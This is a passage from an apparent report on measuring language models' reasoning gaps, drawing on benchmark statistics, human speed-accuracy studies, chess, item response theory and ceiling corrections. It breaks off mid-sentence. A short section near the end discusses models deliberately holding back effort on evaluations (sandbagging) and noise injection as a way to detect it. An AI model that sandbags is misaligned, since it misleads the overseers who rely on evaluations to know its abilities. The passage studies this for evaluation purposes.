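The same ten attempts give a 20% success rate for a single attempt. A user who asks five times gets the 78% only if they recognise the right answer when it appears. A company that needs the model to succeed every time would want the probability that all k attempts succeed, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) writes as pass^k. For two attempts, it is C(2, 2)/C(10, 2), or about 2%.

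As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance at all, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out. It is therefore useless on tests where guessing works. FrontierMath answers are nearly impossible to guess, and the research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 of its problems 32 times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the results:

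| Attempts (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and Epoch AI guessed that the figure would never pass 50%. A hundred further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems all failed. That doesn't prove the problems were impossible for GPT-5. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and there is an 88% chance that 132 attempts will all fail.

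Access to tools probably helped solve some additional problems. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's collection with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had. Together, the systems solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch AI estimated that they would solve less than 70% even with unlimited attempts. This limit applied only to the models of October 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had each scored about 87% on a corrected version of the same problem set (Digital Applied, 2026).

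Repeated attempts can also distort the measured gap between quick and reasoned answers. Quick answers vary between attempts too, so comparing one quick answer with the best of ten reasoned ones would credit reasoning with gains that come from repetition. A fair comparison needs the same number of attempts for each and the same rule for choosing among them.

An evaluator can spend a fixed total budget on one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the largest budget into ten parts raised success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, where each run needs many tokens to make progress, splitting raised success only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with a single long run.

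The largest gain from splitting (50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench) is probably inflated. The language model that graded the answers scored 17% of a checked sample much too high and 18% much too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which would be true of an average. But pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten runs reaches the threshold, so a single score that is too high can make a failed task count as solved, while a score that is too low often has no effect because another run passes.

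### Test-time potential

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, studied how much of the gain from extra attempts remains when the model has to submit one answer. They use "test-time potential" to mean the gain a model can get from extra computation under stated conditions, including the tasks, tools, information and budget, so the same model's potential can change with those conditions.

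Their starting point is already extended reasoning. For mathematics and programming, the single answer they call "Direct" may use up to 131,072 tokens. They tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 in simulated phone and web apps, and 30 on the command line. In the method with the largest budget for independent attempts, the model wrote three answers to each mathematics or programming problem and then chose one to submit. The success rate is

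P(submission correct) = P(at least one answer correct) × P(submission correct, given at least one correct).

In programming, 457 of the 500 sets of answers contained a correct program (a pass@3 of 91.4%), but the models submitted a correct one for only 376, or 82.3% of those 457. Single answers had been correct on 419 problems, so the extra attempts seemed to lower accuracy. Most of the loss came from cases where the judging step returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Picking the program that passed the most examples supplied with the problem raised it to 453, and cost 12% to 49% less because it needed no judging. The candidate programs were identical throughout, so pass@3 stayed the same while the share of correct submissions rose from 75.2% to 90.6%.

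Judging worked better in mathematics, where it raised accuracy by 4.0 points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). But Qwen3-Next wrote a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems and submitted a correct one for only 30, one fewer than when it wrote a single answer.

Yang and colleagues also had two models criticise and revise their own answers. If the first answers have accuracy p, and revision corrects a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones, accuracy changes by

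Δ = (1 − p)r − pd.

If revision corrects 10% of a model's errors but makes 2% of its right answers wrong, it improves accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy is below about 83%. There is a limit because a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

None of the methods raised average success on the app or command-line tasks. The agents could compare plans in advance but could not undo an action and try another. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its own progress every two steps, the number of app tasks it completed fell from 78 to 55. Two of the other models often failed to produce a valid plan or choice, so their results are weak evidence of whether comparing plans would help an agent that could do it properly.

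### Cost and realism

Large budgets are affordable for a single run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size requires twice the budget of the one before.

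Greater precision raises the cost of testing. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) consider a curve showing accuracy when a model picks the best of up to 64 answers. They calculate that a standard design needs 192,000 answers to 100 questions to keep the whole curve within about 3 points. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators also get far less time before a release than they used to, while computing costs rise sharply.

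So far, short runs are a poor substitute for long ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict a research agent's final score from the first 5% to 20% of its run. Their predictions were no better than assuming the score would not change. Given several runs of each task, the models could rank the tasks by how much improvement remained, which would at least help an evaluator decide which tasks should get larger budgets.

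AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a token budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as more do, and rises again when the extra tokens go mainly to runs that will fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for someone paying for results. That budget can be too low for a safety evaluation, since a well-funded attacker may accept a poor return for one success, and falling prices will let others afford the same number of tokens.

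A buyer can also choose a better model. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three answers and a judging step got 52 of 60 problems right at 17.6 cents each, while Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, got 57 right at 10.3 cents. Flash was cheaper at DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half the price.

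## How studies of people separate fast answers from deliberation

Psychologists have studied the link between the speed and accuracy of people's choices for over a century. They can't turn off a person's thinking or count its steps, so they restrict it with a time limit or a distracting task and then have to work out what the restriction changed.

### Speed tests and power tests

A power test gives people enough time to finish and scores them on how many answers are right. A speed test has fairly easy questions, but too many to finish, and scores people on how many they complete. Many tests mix the two. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* uses "speeded" for tests that score people on correct answers but don't give most of them enough time to finish. A low score on such a test can mean that someone couldn't solve the problems or that they ran out of time. Marking a model's unfinished replies wrong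 creates the same ambiguity.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of success "in infinite time". Measuring it doesn't require unlimited time. According to *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, performance on a power test should level off as people slow down, and the plateau can serve as the measure of ability.

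Test designers can check whether a time limit changes what a test measures by comparing people's scores with and without the limit. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports that the two sets of scores correlate well for intelligence tests, so the limit doesn't radically change the task. However, a high correlation shows only that people stay in roughly the same order. The correlation would be perfect even if the limit lowered everyone's score by exactly 20 points.

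Test designers can also use factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many scores in terms of a few underlying abilities. Time-limited intelligence tests tend to produce a separate speed factor, and time-limited reasoning tests correlate better with other time-limited measures than with untimed ones. A time limit therefore seems to add mental speed to what a test measures. The simplest similar check for language models is whether they rank in the same order at small and large reasoning budgets, which they didn't on GSM8K, as described earlier.

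### The speed-accuracy curve

Experimenters can test people at many response times, rather than comparing one time limit with none, and plot accuracy against response time. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the ways of doing this. One is to set a deadline, which people know in advance and can prepare for, for example by settling for less evidence. Another is to have people answer when they get a response signal, such as a tone. Because the tone comes at an unpredictable moment, they approach every question in the same way, and an early tone makes them answer when they are only partway through.

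Forced answering in language models resembles a response signal, and a token limit stated in the prompt resembles a deadline. A study that tested people with both methods on the same task found similar curves, with somewhat lower performance under the response signal. Forced answering and stated token limits can't be used interchangeably for a model such as Qwen3-14B, which hardly shortened its reasoning when told of a limit.

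The usual formula for the curve is

accuracy = L(1 − exp(−r(t − d))) for t > d, and 0 before that,

where t is the time since the question appeared. The intercept, d, is the time at which answers first become better than guesses. The rate, r, sets how quickly accuracy then approaches its maximum, and the asymptote, L, is that maximum.

In *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of how Mandarin readers work out whom a pronoun refers to, the formula gives accuracy as d′ ("d-prime"), which is unrelated to the intercept. d′ measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart, such as acceptable and unacceptable sentences. The standard calculation takes the share of acceptable sentences that a person accepts and the share of unacceptable ones that they wrongly accept, converts both into units of the normal distribution, and subtracts the second from the first. A score of 0 is no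 better than guessing.

With L = 3, r = 1.5 and d = 0.4 seconds, accuracy after one second is

3(1 − exp(−1.5 × 0.6)) = 1.78,

and after three seconds it is

3(1 − exp(−1.5 × 2.6)) = 2.94.

For someone who is equally likely to err in either direction, these scores correspond to about 81% and 93% correct.

Two points aren't enough to determine three parameters. Suppose the person above is Ann, and Ben has L = 2.94, r = 3.1 and d = 0.7.

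| Time | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 1.09 | 0 |
| 1 second | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.42 | 2.69 |
| 3 seconds | 2.94 | 2.94 |

An experimenter who tested Ann and Ben only at one and three seconds would find no difference between them, even though Ann is well above chance while Ben is still guessing, and Ben later overtakes her. The reasoning gap is also a difference between two points on a curve, so two models with equal gaps can differ in the same way.

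Experiments have found differences in single parameters. Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low working memory capacity, roughly the amount they can keep in mind while doing something else. Participants had to name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On strings with conflicting letters, both groups were near chance at the shortest times and about equally accurate at the longest. They differed only in how fast accuracy rose in between, so a test at either extreme would have missed the difference.

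Some studies of reading found the opposite pattern. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* (Franck and Wagers, 2020) describes experiments in which people judged sentences such as "It was the scandal that the celebrity relished", which required them to link the verb to its distant object, "scandal". When extra words increased the distance, final accuracy fell but processing speed stayed the same. Extra time would not have made up for the distance, whereas it did make up for low working memory capacity in the letter task.

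A rising accuracy curve may also be an average of two kinds of answer. According to one early theory, people either guess at once or finish deciding, and accuracy rises with longer time limits only because people guess less often. Heitz describes two results that suggest this is not the full explanation. One researcher removed the trials that looked like guesses from a harder task, and accuracy still rose with time. Another used response signals to prevent early guesses, and accuracy rose in that case too. The same question applies to Qwen3-14B's curve, because much of its rise came as more runs finished.

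Measuring a whole speed–accuracy curve takes many trials. Baek and Park (2023) write in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* that the conventional method needs about 100 trials at each of six to eight response times. Their own method updates its estimate of the curve after every answer and chooses the most informative response time for the next block of trials. In an experiment with people, its estimates closely matched the conventional results with an eighth of the trials.

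### Two answers to the same question

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. According to the traditional account, fast, intuitive thinking produces the wrong answer, and people get the problem right only if slower deliberation corrects that answer.

Researchers test this account with the two-response method, in which each person answers the same problem twice. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical version. The person briefly sees a pattern of four dots in a 3 × 3 grid, which they must remember. They then have three seconds to answer a reasoning problem, a limit based on how long people need to read it, move the mouse and click. After picking the dot pattern out of four options, they answer the problem again with no time limit. The deadline and the memory task are meant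 to keep people from deliberating on their first answer.

Because each person answers twice, researchers can see who changed their mind. Suppose 100 people take part, with these results:

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 68 |

Accuracy rises 10 points, from 20% to 30%. The table also shows that 12 people corrected a wrong answer and 2 abandoned a right one. Of the 30 who ended up right, 18 had been right from the start. A reasoning gap calculated from two accuracy scores leaves out these counts.

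Bago and De Neys (2017) found that many people who ended up with the right answer to a reasoning problem had already given it as their first answer. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reported the same for the bat-and-ball problem in seven more studies. People with greater cognitive capacity also seem to give better first answers. In *The smart intuitor*, capacity correlated 0.44 with getting the first answer right, but only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one.

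These results count against the traditional account only if the first answers were intuitive. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, which used the same method, acknowledges that no time limit or memory load is known to rule out deliberation. To be stricter, its researchers shortened the deadline from 6 to 5.5 seconds and changed the pattern from four crosses in a 3 × 3 grid to five in a 4 × 4 grid. Someone quick at arithmetic might still be able to check within 5.5 seconds that 5 cents works. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* notes that time pressure and mental load reduce the number of analytical answers only slightly. That could mean these answers come from intuition, or that the restrictions don't stop people from deliberating.

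De Neys argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* that no kind of answer should be treated as beyond the reach of intuition. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick are not convinced that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive, though their own work was mainly about wrong answers. The blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023) quotes their summary of 59 studies with 72,310 participants. In those studies, people often held on to the mistaken intuition despite whatever reflection Meyer and Frederick could induce, and many kept their answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

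Both groups' findings imply that deliberation corrects fewer errors than the traditional account suggests, because some people are already right and others keep their wrong answers. Meyer's employer, CUHK Business School, quotes him as saying that initial conclusions can be "very sticky". If so, the two-response method may itself reduce corrections, because it makes people commit to an answer before they deliberate.

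### Fast chess

Chess lets researchers study fast decisions by experts because games have official clocks and software can judge every move. Some researchers have concluded that experts rely mainly on intuition. One study found that players' results in blitz games, with five minutes per player, accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their ratings from slower games. Like the correlation between timed and untimed tests, this shows that the better players are still better in blitz, but all of them could be playing worse than they do in slower games.

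Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, found that grandmasters play worse in blitz than in slow games. They compared 20 grandmasters in slow and blitz tournaments held in the same Dutch town in 1998 and 1999, using 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. Players had an average of 3 minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. A chess program compared each move with the best one it could find and measured the loss in pawns.

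| | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss per move | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

The average loss was larger in blitz for 18 of the 20 players. Even so, the program found no error in 73% of their blitz moves.

An experiment that Vidulich and Tsang review resembles the two-response method. Chess players thought aloud for up to five minutes about a position and then chose a move. The moves they chose were better than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones.

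Comparing fast and slow moves within the same game gives a different result. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves by professional players. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best one. The difference was still 1.8 percentage points after they controlled for the time left on the clock, how much computation the position required and how clearly the best move stood out.

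Sunde and colleagues suggest that players think longer about positions they find harder, in ways that the study's measures of difficulty don't fully capture. Worse moves after longer thought therefore don't show that the thinking made them worse. The same problem arises when researchers sort a model's runs by length. To measure the effect of time, the experimenter has to set the limit rather than let the player choose how long to think.

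Vidulich and Tsang found that in world championship games, moves that took less than a minute generally had smaller losses than slower ones, except in the last five moves before a time limit, when players had to hurry. A fast move can also follow long thought, since players can prepare a reply while their opponent is thinking. A player's clock doesn't record this deliberation, much as a count of visible tokens doesn't include hidden reasoning.

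### A Go program without search

Researchers can remove deliberation completely from a game-playing program. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, has a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Normally, a search program uses the network repeatedly to explore possible continuations before picking a move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the network alone by having it play the move it rated most probable.

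AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while its network alone had a rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

A 75% chance of winning is odds of 3 to 1, and each further 200 points multiplies the odds by about three. The 2,130-point difference therefore implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of the version with search. No tournament could confirm these odds directly, so the estimate depends on the rating scale remaining accurate across opponents of intermediate strength.

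The network was still a strong player without search. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015. A system can therefore gain a great deal from deliberation even when its quick answers are already very good.

Those quick answers were good partly because of search. During training, the program searched before every move, and the developers adjusted the network to match the moves that the search selected. The network could then produce in a single pass results that had needed search. Testing the finished network without search measures how well it plays now, but doesn't show that it could have learned to play that well without search.

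### What carries over to language models

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes human decisions in terms of a model that continues text. In this theory, an answer given under time pressure or mental load comes from a short sequence of tokens, and a deliberate answer comes from a long, uninterrupted chain of thought. A task such as rehearsing digits disrupts the chain by competing with it. For the bat-and-ball problem, the theory treats 10 cents as a possible immediate continuation and 5 cents as the product of step-by-step reasoning. This explanation fits the traditional account better than it fits Bago and De Neys' results, although the theory also allows that well-learned responses may need only a short sequence.

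*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) applies mental load to models by having them answer questions about sentences while also doing a calculation. With the extra task, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini more often misread implausible sentences as saying something plausible. Other models didn't show this pattern. The extra task may not work on models as it does on people, because a model can look back at anything in its prompt, while a person has to hold a dot pattern in memory.

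Time limits carry over less well to AI models, whose reasoning is measured in tokens rather than seconds. A person's response time includes reading the question and pressing a key, while a model has processed the whole question before it writes its first token. The same number of tokens also takes different amounts of computation in different models. A rate r measured per token therefore can't be compared with one measured per second, and comparing per-token rates between models is risky too.

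Another difference is that a time limit applies to all of a person's thinking, while a token limit restricts only what a model writes. A grandmaster with 7.5 seconds can still silently work through a few variations. A model that must answer immediately gets one forward pass per token of its answer, plus any computation it does over filler tokens. Its quick answers are therefore more like the moves of AlphaGo Zero's network without search than those of a grandmaster playing blitz.

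In one respect, models are much easier to study than people, because an evaluator can restart them from the same state. The Mandarin study had people respond to 18 tones after each sentence, one every 350 milliseconds, and the researchers note that responses to the same sentence aren't independent. People also remember what they have read, so the researchers spread the versions of each sentence over six sessions. An evaluator can give a model the same text as often as needed, with a different limit each time, and the restarted model retains no memory of earlier attempts.

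This also avoids the main weakness of the two-response method. The evaluator can collect quick and reasoned answers in separate runs, so the model never sees its quick answer before it reasons. With enough runs of each kind, the evaluator can estimate how often the model gets a particular question right with and without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues went further and restarted a model partway through its reasoning, which nobody can do with a person.

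## How other fields handle tests that are too easy and effort that is withheld

A measured reasoning gap can be wrong because the test is too easy or because the model holds back. On an easy test, extended reasoning has little room to raise the score. If a model holds back on its quick answers, the gap comes out too large, and if it holds back when it reasons, the gap comes out too small. Psychologists have long had to test people who find ordinary tests too easy, and doctors to examine people who may not be trying. Their methods rely on some reference besides the score, such as the results of earlier test-takers, and AI evaluators often lack an equivalent.

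### How little an easy question reveals

Item response theory, which test designers use widely, gives each question its own difficulty. The probability that a person answers it correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The number a, called discrimination, measures how sharply P rises with ability. When a = 1, the model matches the assumption behind log-odds described earlier.

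The information that a question provides about a person's ability is

a²P(1 − P).

The information a question provides about someone's ability is greatest when P, their chance of answering correctly, is 50%, where it equals 0.25a². At 98% it is 0.0196a², about a thirteenth as much, because people of quite different abilities would nearly all get the question right. A question that someone has a 2% chance of answering correctly is equally uninformative.

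The information from each question adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, a hundred questions give a standard error of 0.20 if the person has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, and 0.71 if the chance is 98%. At 98%, it would take almost 1,300 questions to reach 0.20.

Test designers estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of earlier test-takers, and AI evaluators can do the same with the answers of earlier models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this and suggests that it could delay saturation, because an ability estimate captures differences between strong models on hard questions better than plain accuracy does.

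The reasoning gap complicates this, because a question's difficulty can depend on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning. Tracking five cups through a hundred swaps is very hard without writing and easy with it, while recalling an obscure fact may be about as hard either way. A single difficulty rating per question therefore can't describe both conditions. Before placing both results on one ability scale, an evaluator would have to check whether the questions keep the same order of difficulty with and without reasoning.

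### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test updates its estimate of a person's ability after each answer and picks the question that gives the most information at that level. A strong test-taker soon gets only hard questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) proposes such tests as an alternative to fixed benchmarks.

It takes less work to pick one small set of informative questions and give it to every model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes several ways to choose the set using results from models already run on the full test. One ranks questions by their total information about those models. Another builds the set one question at a time, always adding the question that most reduces the standard errors of the models' ability estimates.

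Sets chosen in these ways will probably become too easy sooner than the full test. Current models get the most informative questions right about half the time, and a much better model would get nearly all of them right. The researchers also discarded questions on which the models' results hardly differed. That saves money now, but it can remove questions that every current model fails, which are the ones needed to test a future model.

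An adaptive test also can't get harder than the hardest question in its pool. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* compared an adaptive intelligence test with a conventional one in mathematically gifted children and found similar ceiling effects in both. On an arithmetic subtest with a maximum score of 19, the children averaged 16.6.

### Harder tests for gifted children and for models

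Researchers can also give gifted children a test made for older students. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people. The study found most of its groups by giving seventh graders the SAT, a test for high-school students. Children who would all have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age got widely different scores on the SAT.

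A test pitched a year above students' level may still be too easy for some of them. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, ninth-graders took a version suited to high-ability students their age or average students a year older. Some still got perfect scores, though fewer than about 5% did on any one part. Even a ceiling effect that small makes correlations with other measures look smaller than they are.

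This method works because older students have already taken the test, so testers know what each score means. AI evaluators have no older group of models whose test they can borrow, so they must ask human experts to write harder questions. Epoch AI did this when it added Tier 4 to FrontierMath. The problem writers, mostly mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, typically spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a problem that software could grade.

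量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% when the test came out in July 2025 to 97.6%, scored by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. When the test came out, Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The mathematician who wrote that problem said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

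The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two are public, so 41 count towards the score, and 97.6% means 40 correct answers. The revision explains little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to answer correctly in 2025, a score of 5% on the original 50 would have been only about 8% on the other 31.

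On the revised set, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, or 37 correct answers. Astra's lead of three problems could easily be due to chance, so the test no longer separates the two models. It was just as poor at measuring the reasoning gap when it was new, because no model's gap could then have exceeded about 5 points.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody needs to know the solutions in advance. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. The test leaves models a lot of room to improve, but for now it can't rank the four that solved none. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some of the conjectures may be impossible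 to settle by any method.

### Correcting scores for a ceiling

If a harder test isn't available, researchers can try to estimate what the scores would have been without a ceiling. The usual tool is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced for data with a cut-off. It assumes that each person has a true score y*, and that the test records

y = y* if y* is below the maximum b, and y = b otherwise.

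The model treats a score below the maximum as exact and a maximum score as a lower bound on the true score. It then estimates the average true score from all the results. Discarding people who reach the maximum instead removes the strongest test-takers from the data. *Robustness of statistical methods* calls this truncation and distinguishes it from the model's approach.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, adapted the Tobit model to compare two scores from the same people, much as the reasoning gap compares two scores from the same AI system. They first simulated tests in which they knew the true difference. With 100 people, ordinary averages underestimated a medium-sized improvement by 15% when 10% of people scored the maximum on the first test, and by 39% when 30% did. If scores were also more spread out on the second test, the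 underestimates were 44% and 72%. The Tobit estimates were nearly unbiased throughout.

Wang and Li then reanalysed a memory experiment in which 96 young adults tried to recall lists of 12 words. A third of them recalled all 12 on one occasion, and 42% did so on the next. The average rose by 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant. The Tobit model estimated the improvement at 0.38 words, more than twice as much, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.76. The correction made the improvement statistically significant, but the true improvement could still be close to zero.

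The statistical model can recover information about people at the ceiling only because it assumes a shape for the distribution of true scores, usually the normal curve. That assumption substitutes for an outside reference, and it is hard to justify for AI models because released models are a small, selected group and many are successive versions of one another. An evaluator with one AI model and one test has no distribution to work with.

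Accuracy also levels off gradually as it nears the ceiling. The Tobit model would treat a score of 97% as unaffected by the ceiling, even though accuracy barely rises with ability in that range. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* examined these corrections for patients' questionnaires and concluded that it is better to choose a measure without a ceiling than to correct for one afterward.

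### Linking many tests on one scale

Evaluators can also combine tests of different difficulty, so that some test is always in the useful range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the formula from item response theory to a model's average score on a whole benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

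Suppose Model X scores 90% on an easy test and Model Y scores 40% on a hard one. X and Y have no test in common, but Model Z scored 70% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, Z's scores imply that the hard test is 2.23 units more difficult. X's capability is 2.20 units above the easy test's difficulty, so it is slightly below the hard test's difficulty. X should therefore score about 49% on the hard test, compared with Y's 40%.

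Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. The unit has no natural meaning, but capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons. Epoch AI continuously updates a version called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

A scale like this could help measure the reasoning gap. An evaluator could treat one model with reasoning on and off as two models, score the quick answers on easier tests and the reasoned answers on harder ones, and subtract one capability estimate from the other. Neither test score would then have to be near 0% or 100%.

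This works only if enough models take both the easy and the hard tests. Such overlap is common for models in their usual settings. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Results for quick answers are much scarcer, and fewer are coming from leading models as developers remove the option to turn reasoning off.

Linking also carries over the faults of the original scores. Before the June revision, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores, so the formula overestimates the test's difficulty or underestimates the models' capability. Many of the scores Ho and colleagues collected came from outside sources that used different prompts, tools and amounts of computation. If a model wrote out its working in a supposedly quick answer, the linked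 estimate of its quick-answer capability would include the benefit of that working.

A single number for capability hides differences between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. These differences matter even more for the reasoning gap, because reasoning can add tens of points in mathematics but lower accuracy on everyday knowledge. A gap measured in capability units would therefore depend on which tests the evaluator included. Even splitting one benchmark into two would double the weight of its subject.

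The scale is least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. When nearly all scores on a test are close to zero, they don't show how quickly scores will rise once models improve. For this reason, Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest on their scale, and models saturated it nine months later.

### Measuring incomplete effort in a muscle

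All of these remedies assume that the test-taker is trying. Physiologists can't assume this when they ask someone to contract a muscle as hard as possible, because a weak contraction may come from a weak muscle or from incomplete effort. They can tell the two apart with the interpolated twitch technique, stimulating the muscle or its nerve electrically during the contraction. If the force increases, the person was not fully using the muscle.

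The size of the increase means little alone, so the researcher also stimulates the muscle at rest and compares the two:

activation = 1 − (added twitch / resting twitch).

If the stimulus adds 2 newtons during the contraction and produces 40 newtons at rest, activation is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. If the resting twitch were 4 newtons, the same increase would mean 50%. The experts surveyed in *Neuromuscular electrical stimulation during maximal voluntary contraction* considered this formula more valid than the main alternative, which leaves out the resting twitch and uses only the forces during the voluntary and stimulated contractions.

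Some researchers use the result to decide whose data to accept. In *Spinal excitability is increased in the torque-depressed isometric steady state*, every participant had to reach at least 95% activation, with spoken encouragement and a live display of their force. *Voluntary activation failure is detectable in some myositis patients* reports that healthy people do this reliably when they have practised and can see their force. Researchers have found added twitches in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome and fibromyalgia. An added twitch shows that activation was incomplete, but not whether the person was unwilling or unable to do more.

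The technique has faults even in muscle. *Muscle Fatigue Affects the Interpolated Twitch Technique When Assessed Using Electrically-Induced Contractions* calls it the gold standard but describes an experiment in which the added twitch became relatively larger as single muscle fibres taken from mice tired. In a person, researchers would have attributed this to the nervous system, but isolated fibres have no nervous system. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *The Non-linear Relationship between Muscle Voluntary Activation Level and Voluntary Force*, also report that activation is not proportional to the share of maximum force.

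The closest method for AI is to add random noise to a model and see whether its score improves, which would be surprising if it had been performing at its best. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that this can bring out abilities a model was hiding.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the resting twitch, which shows that the stimulus reaches the muscle. If adding noise to a model doesn't raise its score, they can't tell whether the model was already trying or the noise didn't work. If noise raises the score from 50% to 60%, the model could score at least 60%, but its full ability might be 62% or 95%. Evaluators can check a method on a model that researchers have trained to hide a known ability, but success there doesn't guarantee success on a model that hides its ability in some other way.

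### Scores below chance

Doctors and courts sometimes have to decide whether a person is faking memory loss. One method is to ask questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

As Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, point out, guessing produces a range of scores, which researchers should calculate from the binomial distribution. On 50 two-choice questions, the probability of getting k or fewer right by guessing is

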